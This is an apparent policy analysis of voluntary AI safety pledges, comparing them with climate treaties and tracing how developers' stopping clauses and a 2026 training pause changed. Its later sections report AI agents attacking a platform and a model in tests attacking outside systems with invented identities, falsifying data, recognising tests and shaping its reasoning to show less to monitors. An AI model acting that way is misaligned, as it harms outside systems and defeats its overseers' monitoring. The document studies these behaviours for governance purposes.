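| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.4 |

Once the weight falls below 0.4, everyone has joined, and lowering it further only makes the pledges shallower. At 0.1, six signatories deliver half the total restraint that three would under the demanding procedure. Each is still better off than a member of the three-party deal because it gives up so little. Companies could sincerely prefer a pledge that everyone signs but that restrains them less in total, so full membership is weak evidence of restraint.

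Harstad finds that pledge and review suits problems with many potential parties, few of whom are committed to joining regardless of the terms. Nearly 200 countries could join a climate agreement, but perhaps only a dozen companies can train a frontier model, so there is much less to gain from broad membership in an AI agreement.

Theorists disagree even about climate agreements. In *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, Eichner and Schopf (2021) compared the Kyoto and Paris designs using a related model. In a large set of economies, Kyoto's design left some countries better off and none worse off than Paris's did, although the Paris coalition was larger. Barrett leans the other way in *Consensus Treaties*. Under a somewhat looser assumption about rational behavior than usual, countries often do better with a treaty that sets effort at the best level they will all accept.

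### What happened after Kyoto and Paris

The coverage of the two climate treaties fits Harstad's account. Kyoto's binding targets required 37 countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels. Seven of the industrialized countries on the treaty's original list, including Japan, Russia and Canada, stayed out of its second period. Under Paris, 195 countries made pledges.

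This is a weak test, however. Harstad built the model to explain those facts, and calculated the weight for Paris, about 1/97, as the value that would produce 195 members. With that weight, a group of up to 28 committed countries would prefer the Paris procedure, and a group of 37 would prefer Kyoto's. The switch could also have other causes. Several countries that were poor in the 1990s had become large emitters by 2015, so their participation mattered more. Harstad acknowledges that two treaties are too few to support firm conclusions.

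Under the Paris Agreement, the European Union pledged to cut emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels, and the United States pledged to cut them by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels. These cuts look substantial on paper, but countries chose their own base years, and a government that misses its target has not broken a legal obligation.

Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries that had no target under the Kyoto Protocol, and a review that checked only whether members kept their promises would have missed this. The countries that stayed in for the first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, some by buying emission credits from others. Russia and Ukraine were well below theirs because much of their heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Canada found its target costly and withdrew in 2011,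 so its likely failure was not recorded as non-compliance.

Barrett explains this pattern by separating the decision to join from the decision to comply. By international custom, states should honor the treaties they sign, but they are not obliged to sign. In Barrett's basic model, a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving is also strong enough to keep them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. The hard part is getting states to join. High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaty required little, or that states that would have failed to comply never joined.

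The effect of the Paris Agreement is harder to judge. Global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015, but they grew more slowly than in the preceding decade, and nobody can observe what they would have been without the agreement. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its first departure did not lead others to leave, which counts against the hope that members will stay for fear of setting off an exodus. When an agreement demands little, the remaining members can easily keep to it after one leaves, so a member has little reason to fear that its departure will make the agreement collapse.

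### The developers outside

AI pledges vary in which developers sign them. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only developer from mainland China among the 16 signatories at Seoul in 2024, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

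These absences matter more the closer the outsiders are to the frontier. The usual comparison is between proprietary models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is a reasonable but inexact proxy for the gap between US and Chinese developers, because Chinese companies make nearly all of the best open-weight models but also keep some models closed.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Other estimates are somewhat longer:

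- Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers train with those tests in mind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that Mozilla campaigns for open models, and that its figure applies to models running on large hosted systems. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 accelerator chips, and the models that fit on a single server score markedly lower.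 These hardware requirements matter for who can misuse a downloaded model, but they matter less for a race between developers, because Moonshot and its peers have the hardware to run what they build.

Suppose a coalition of US developers halved its pace of capability gains. An outsider 93 days behind that kept its own pace would catch up in about six months, and one nine months behind would take a year and a half. The coalition would then have to accept a rival at the frontier or speed up again.

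That calculation assumes that the outsider's progress does not depend on the leaders, which is unlikely. Outsiders read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and learn from seeing which products work. They can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. If half of an outsider's progress came from following the leaders, a coalition that halved its pace would also slow the outsider by a quarter. The outsider would then need about a year to close a 93-day gap, and three years to close a nine-month one. An outsider that depended entirely on the leaders would never catch up. A good estimate of this dependence would be more useful for judging how long a coalition could hold back than a more precise measure of the lag.

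The public evidence on distillation is mostly accusations. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling US models, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on US companies using Chinese models. According to the Japanese trade site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open models had 235 corporate signatories by the end of that week, including Google and OpenAI. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. @IT also notes that developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because the legal status of model weights is unclear.

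Outsiders could also keep racing one another. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. In Gan's model, a lone outsider relaxes once its rivals have stepped back. These four well-funded companies would still have each other as rivals, so they would not have that reason to relax even if every US developer stopped.

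One remedy is to attach benefits to membership, for instance by linking it to trade. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, argues that such benefits may be useful mainly because they would let the coalition demand more without losing too many members, rather than because they would enlarge it.

### Companies or governments as members

A pledge among companies faces different obstacles from an agreement between governments. Barrett warns against applying treaty models directly to firms, because firms can sign contracts. Where cooperation between firms is legal, a court can enforce their agreement, so it does not always have to be in each party's interest. US developers could in principle write a pledge with damages for breach, if competition law allowed it. But a contract would not oblige anyone to join, and a US court would have little power over a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou.

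A government can compel every developer on its territory. A binding limit in US law would end free-riding among US companies, since none could opt out and keep training in the US. It would be what Gan calls a common rule for domestic developers. Wider participation would then depend on which other governments adopt the same limit.

If the United States and China both did, the number of parties would fall from a dozen or so companies to two states. This is a substantial advantage because, in Barrett's theory, two parties can always sustain full cooperation if they care enough about the future. That result depends on who is made worse off by punishment.

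If two parties meet repeatedly in the example with a benefit of 0.6, each gets 0.2 per round while both restrain themselves. If one cheats, the agreement requires it to make amends by restraining itself for a round while the other does not. The wronged party gets 0.6 in that round, three times its usual payoff, so it is happy to insist on the punishment. With six parties, the five wronged ones would also get 0.6 each during the punishment, but they would get 2.6 each if they forgave the cheat and all six continued to restrain themselves. They would be tempted to forgive, and a party that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that the threat of a renewed race can keep two firms at a safe pace may therefore not hold for six.

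An agreement between two governments also faces difficulties that one between companies does not. No court can force the governments to comply, so each must find it in its own interest to keep the agreement. They compete for military advantage as well as for customers, and may mind losing to each other more than two companies would. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of enmity makes competitors take more risks. Developers in third countries would remain outside the agreement, though they are currently further from the frontier.

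A government may also sign an agreement and then not ratify it. US negotiators at Kyoto accepted a 7 percent emissions cut, a stronger target than they had wanted, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Kyoto took effect without the United States, but a two-state agreement would have been left with only one member.

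## How demanding developers' pledges have been

Companies are more willing to sign a pledge that requires little of them, so a long list of signatories is hard to interpret without knowing the terms. Five questions cover most of the differences between the documents frontier developers have signed or written.

- What does the pledge restrict? A promise about practices, such as testing, may cost a developer no time at all. A promise about release keeps a model from customers, but the developer can still use the model to help build the next one. A promise about training closes that gap, and a promise about pace limits how fast capabilities may grow even when no test has raised an alarm.
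- Can outsiders measure it? They can check a date or an amount of compute far more easily than an "adequate" safeguard.
- What triggers it? Some promises apply from the day of signing, and others only once a model can do something dangerous.
- Who decides that a model has reached the trigger?
- Does the promise lapse if rivals do not follow?

A promise to train nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP before 2028, whatever rivals did, would do well on all five, and none of the pledges below is nearly as demanding.

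### The joint texts of 2023 and 2024

In the eight White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to test their models internally and with outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help users recognize AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges. None of the commitments requires a company to halt a model's development or release, so a company that tested a model, found it dangerous and released it anyway would have kept its promise to test. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report on a model, but not whether it has "prioritized" research on societal risks, because the text doesn't specify how much research is required.

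In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies affirmed these practices in nearly the same words. Each also agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", a company that could not reduce the risk enough would not develop or deploy the model at all. This promise covers training as well as release and makes no exception for what rivals do.

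The weakness of the Seoul promise is that each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own models against them and judges its own safeguards. Home governments contribute "as appropriate". The companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. How demanding the promise is therefore depends on the policy each signatory went on to write.

Some developers published policies that left out part of what they had promised. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed at Seoul, had no conditions for halting development. Meta made one of the plainest commitments, promising to stop development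 if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. But Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which arguably weakens the promise once a rival's model can do the same harm.

### How three stopping clauses changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a strong stopping clause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company pledged to pause training more powerful models if scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The policy also set numerical requirements for testing, including a maximum of three months between evaluations and a sixfold safety margin.

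Those numbers made it possible to identify failures. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. Both changes may have been sensible, but they left outsiders with less to check.

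Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the company's core promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed the company to lower those safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the promise with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. For AI that can automate top-level research, for example, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model, while it plans to complete ambitious research projects on how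 to achieve such security.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case for accepting the risks relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this is not a commitment, since any company has that freedom.

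OpenAI's stopping clause also became more flexible. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company said it would not develop a model further if the risk was still "Critical" after safeguards. Version 2, published in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capabilities, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI can therefore keep training a Critical model if it considers the safeguards sufficient.

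Version 2 also introduced a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast essay for 80,000 Hours, sums this up as permission to cut corners if someone else does. This summary is harsher than the text, because OpenAI also promised to announce any such change, establish that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

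Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other protective steps if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company's response "may" involve a hold. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

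| Pledge | What it restricts | Trigger | Who decides | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Practices | None | Each developer | No change |
| Seoul, 2024 | Practices, release and training | Risk above the developer's own threshold | Each developer | No change |
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | Release and training | Capabilities ahead of safeguards | Anthropic | Safeguards could be lower, under a later footnote |
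| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Release and training, in two situations | A highly capable model | Anthropic | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Release at High, training at Critical | Capability evaluations | OpenAI | Safeguards may be lower, with conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Release and possibly training | Capability evaluations | Google DeepMind | May not apply the framework |

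None of these pledges restricts the pace of development, and their triggers are hard to measure. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for instance, is met when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more on benchmark scores. Scores are easier to check, but a benchmark can become outdated long before a company revises its policy.

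### Pledges that depend on rivals

All three companies now make at least some of their restraint conditional on what others do. Anthropic's version is the most detailed, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July 2026, retains the appendix that contains it. The appendix concerns "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

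- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is when competition is most dangerous. The first promise also cannot produce a delay much longer than the company's lead, so a developer three months ahead would stop for about three months at most.

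The main argument for conditional pledges is that they do not put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company can also promise more when it knows the pledge will lapse if others race than it would if it had to keep the pledge alone.

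Gan's model supports only part of this argument. In the model, a developer that restrains itself alone loses profits but still makes a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on some developers being more careful than others, a difference Gan leaves out.

The main objection to Anthropic's second promise is that developers may all wait for one another. If every developer made the promise and they all had strong safeguards, each would have to maintain them, which could help preserve existing restraint. But the promise gives no developer a reason to go first, and if none had strong safeguards, they could all race without breaking their word.

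Requiring strong evidence about every competitor makes the condition especially hard to meet. Since restraint by two of Gan's three developers is enough to remove most of the risk, a promise could instead take effect once one other leading developer has made the same promise. It would also be easier to apply, because anyone can see whether a company has signed a text, while judging the quality of its safeguards takes inside knowledge.

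Weakening a promise may also affect what others are willing to promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented the earlier policy as unconditional and could have included a condition about rivals if it had meant one. The footnote on lowering safeguards weakens that argument a little, though few readers would have taken it for the main message. Anthropic says that when it changed the policy, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued. Nobody therefore knows whether it would have kept the original promise in that situation.

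### Amodei's three steps

Seven months after that revision, Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

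His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its staff and training processes. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed immediately and without conditions to the first step, giving evaluators access, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Outsiders can easily check whether evaluators have access, but a developer could grant it and still train at full speed. The second and third steps do limit pace, but both depend on other parties. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

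The third step may also come too late for the danger Amodei describes. According to The Indian Express, he opposes US companies slowing down alone if Chinese developers remain free to advance. He wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years, partly through tighter chip controls, which he thinks would leave more room to negotiate limits later. The two countries could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, and perhaps later set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. If a dangerous group of agents is less than a year away, the second step would have to provide most of the protection.

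Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Musk also responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Within three weeks, both men's companies had signed the White House Accord, but it limits neither compute nor the pace of development.

Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own restraints. He argues that each part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public, and that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they became inconvenient. He also doubts that evaluators will stay independent when companies host them and they work without government backing.

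The first objection applies most strongly to the second step, since a limit on everyone's pace could help the leading company stay ahead. But any common limit would have this effect, even one that a government designed, so the objection is more a reason to scrutinize the terms than to reject a limit. Anthropic's record supports the second objection, because the company had rewritten its own stopping clause earlier that year.

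### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work in stages before Amodei's essay appeared, though news reports often described these stages as a single pause. Several of the stages affected reinforcement learning (RL), a phase of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

| What OpenAI paused | When | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July | OpenAI cleared each type of work under new controls |
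| RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | From 7 August | Each task could resume once it met them |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | – |

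OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave no starting date for the hold on the company's largest run. OpenAI later wrote that this hold had lasted longer than the two-week pause. The run restarted a little over five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the hold probably lasted between two and six weeks.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's pledge, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards during the development of such a model, and the company paused the Astra work that lacked them before it had confirmed the rating. Axios'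 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

But the pledge did not cover everything that went wrong. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the models that carried it out were below the level at which the framework required the strictest safeguards during development. OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided.

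Altman called for the industry to coordinate on shared safety standards, but OpenAI slowed its training without waiting for its rivals, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) observed. This is evidence that a frontier developer will accept a short delay after a serious failure of its own, but it is weak evidence of whether one would accept a delay of several months or slow down before anything had gone wrong.

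OpenAI's two-week training pause slowed its pace only slightly. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 6 percent in two weeks. That is an upper estimate of the growth lost to the pause, because smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The new monitoring may demand more of OpenAI than the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the model activity it covers, and will keep doing so for as long as it continues. OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

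OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

### What outside testers concluded about Astra

OpenAI argued for releasing Astra on the grounds that it behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company built a test resembling the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with a very hard hacking task and a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its own past coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

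A sharp improvement of this kind could mean that the models have fewer problems or that they have learned to evade detection. METR (2026) had raised the second possibility in its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, warning that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials, sometimes by inventing identities and submitting malicious code to open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behavior. In a separate evaluation, the institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety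 research.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 percent of samples at one high setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

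Rodriguez describes this as testers telling OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. That fits Apollo's conclusion about its own tests, but the UK institute reported both specific failures and reassuring results. Neither evaluator could block the release under OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI's own results were a further reason for caution. The company relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and less of Astra's misbehavior showed up there than earlier models' had. Astra was also much better at controlling that reasoning. When told to change how it reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words, it complied in 61 percent of cases of a given length, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that most of the worrying results came from tests in which the model was told to evade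 monitoring, and that Astra followed safety restrictions more often than its predecessor.

Transformer called the release irresponsible because OpenAI knew that its most important evidence of alignment was questionable. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would hold off on further scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. On paper, this is stronger than many earlier pledges because it restricts training and does not depend on what rivals do. But Pachocki did not specify the level, and Transformer asked what level would trigger the pledge if Astra had not already done so.

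## What periodic review adds to a pledge

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promise about monitoring until the company names a level and someone else measures it. Periodic review is supposed to address this kind of problem. A full review has five steps, and a failure at one weakens the later ones.

- The developer reports what it has done. The pledge has to be specific enough for a report to reveal a breach, and a developer that judges its own conduct will tend to judge it kindly.
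- An independent assessor checks the report. The assessor needs expertise, access to the evidence and an income that does not depend on a favorable answer.
- Someone publishes the result, along with what the assessor could not examine. This fails if the developer can remove the important parts.
- Outsiders compare developers. They need common measures, and assessors who will risk annoying the companies that let them in.
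- The developer revises its pledge. Reviewers hope it will promise more, but it can also promise less, as Anthropic did when it relaxed testing requirements that it had failed to meet.

In theory, a bad review that carries no penalty need not change anyone's behavior. Barrett (2015) calls such a review "cheap talk", and a player who cares only about payoffs should ignore it. But people in other experiments had responded to disapproval even when it carried no penalty, so Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested whether players would do the same in a game that resembled climate negotiations.

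### Review in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) divided 195 students in Germany into groups of five. Each player received 5 black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the five players. Contributions could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would cost each player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Each chip above 50 lowered its probability by two percentage points, so a group that contributed all 100 chips was safe.

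A group had only 25 black chips, so it could reduce the danger only by giving up expensive red ones. Above 50 chips, contributing a red chip cost a player €1 and returned an expected €0.45 to that player and €2.25 to the group as a whole. Each player would finish with €24 if everyone contributed everything, compared with €14.50 if nobody contributed. But each player would do best by keeping their red chips while the others contributed theirs.

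The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then announced a pledge, and the players contributed in two rounds. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone saw everyone else's numbers after each stage. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

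Review raised players' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Targets were significantly higher when players gave grades after the pledges or at the end. Pledges were higher in all three versions with review, although the evidence for this was weaker. When grading came after the pledges or midway, contributions did not clearly differ from those in the version without review.

The best result came from grading at the end. Nobody could respond to a grade by then, so any effect must have come from players expecting to be judged. Average contributions were 19 percent higher than without review, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent. With ten groups in each of these two versions, a difference this large could still be due to chance (P = 0.112).

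The regression estimates suggest that review at the end raised proposed targets by about 13 chips. An increase of that size was associated with about 14 more chips pledged by the group as a whole, but the higher pledges by themselves accounted for only about 4 more chips contributed. Players' expectations of each other mattered at least as much. Players who saw high pledges expected more from the others, and players who expected more contributed more.

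Pledges were useful mainly as a warning sign. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave hardly anything. Once contributions had begun, players also graded themselves about a full grade better than their peers graded them, which is a reason for caution about companies that assess themselves.

Seeing what others did could also hurt cooperation. In the six groups that contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, an average of 1.66 players per group gave five chips or fewer in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the 11 most successful groups. When someone free-rode, players who were willing to cooperate cut their own contributions in the second round. A review that exposes one careless developer could likewise lead others to reduce their safety efforts.

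The experiment fits frontier AI better than climate policy in one respect, because it had five players, which is close to the number of leading developers but far below the number of countries. Even players in the version without review knew exactly what everyone had contributed, so the experiment tested the effect of disapproval but not the effect of revealing what others had done. That second effect may matter more for AI developers, whose safety work and use of compute are largely hidden. The players also went through the process only once and never revised their pledges, so the experiment could not show whether repeated reviews raise ambition over time.

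Students playing for a few tens of euros have no customers, employees or regulators who might react to a bad grade, and no investors urging them to race. The 19 percent could therefore be too low or too high for companies.

Pledge and review did better in another laboratory test, which used a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining model. It made groups more efficient in every setting tested. The researchers suggest that some people were willing to cooperate if others did, and that pledge and review let them test their partners' intentions without risk.

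### What companies disclosed about the 2023 commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 included no monitoring and, apart from reports on models, did not commit companies to telling the public what they had done. For their own review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to a model's weights to staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

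The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, but it had joined only in July 2024. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. If so, the difference reflects which companies signed first more than any effect of signing.

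| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
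| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share it with the US government |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Reporting on models | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no audio or image models |

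The security score has two values because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Security has the lowest score with either value. It matters for any attempt to slow down because an outsider that stole a leading model would catch up at once.

These scores measure public disclosure. A company may protect its models well and publish nothing about it, perhaps for good reason, because a detailed account of its defenses could help an attacker. Other scoring choices were generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

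The study also doesn't measure what the companies would have done without the commitments, so it cannot show that these commitments reduced risk, compute or pace. Without an agreed test, Meta and the researchers judged the same pledge differently. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, while the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. The researchers recommend that future commitments define success and require a public report, for example after six months.

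### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Assessors with inside access can go further than those who base their scores on public documents. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models since October 2025. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the February 2026 report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Earlier METR research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this type.

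Review worked roughly as intended here. An outsider examined a company's argument, found it weak and said so in public. The review did not bind Anthropic, because the company's own officers still decide which risks to accept. It was also slow. According to METR's *Updates*, the review of the February report appeared on 8 May, and reviews of two sections of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about half in three months, so a review that takes this long is partly out of date when it appears.

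METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their AI agents. A staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in early 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A company can fix a flaw as soon as it learns of it, so such tests can reduce risk even if nobody outside the company reads the results. In Gan's racing model, better safety research also lowers risk, although developers offset part of the gain by going faster.

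### The White House Accord

Six leading companies promised independent assessment in the White House Accord of September 2026, which has four layers of control and audit. They had set no dates when they signed, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they agreed on several dates with the government's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
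|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
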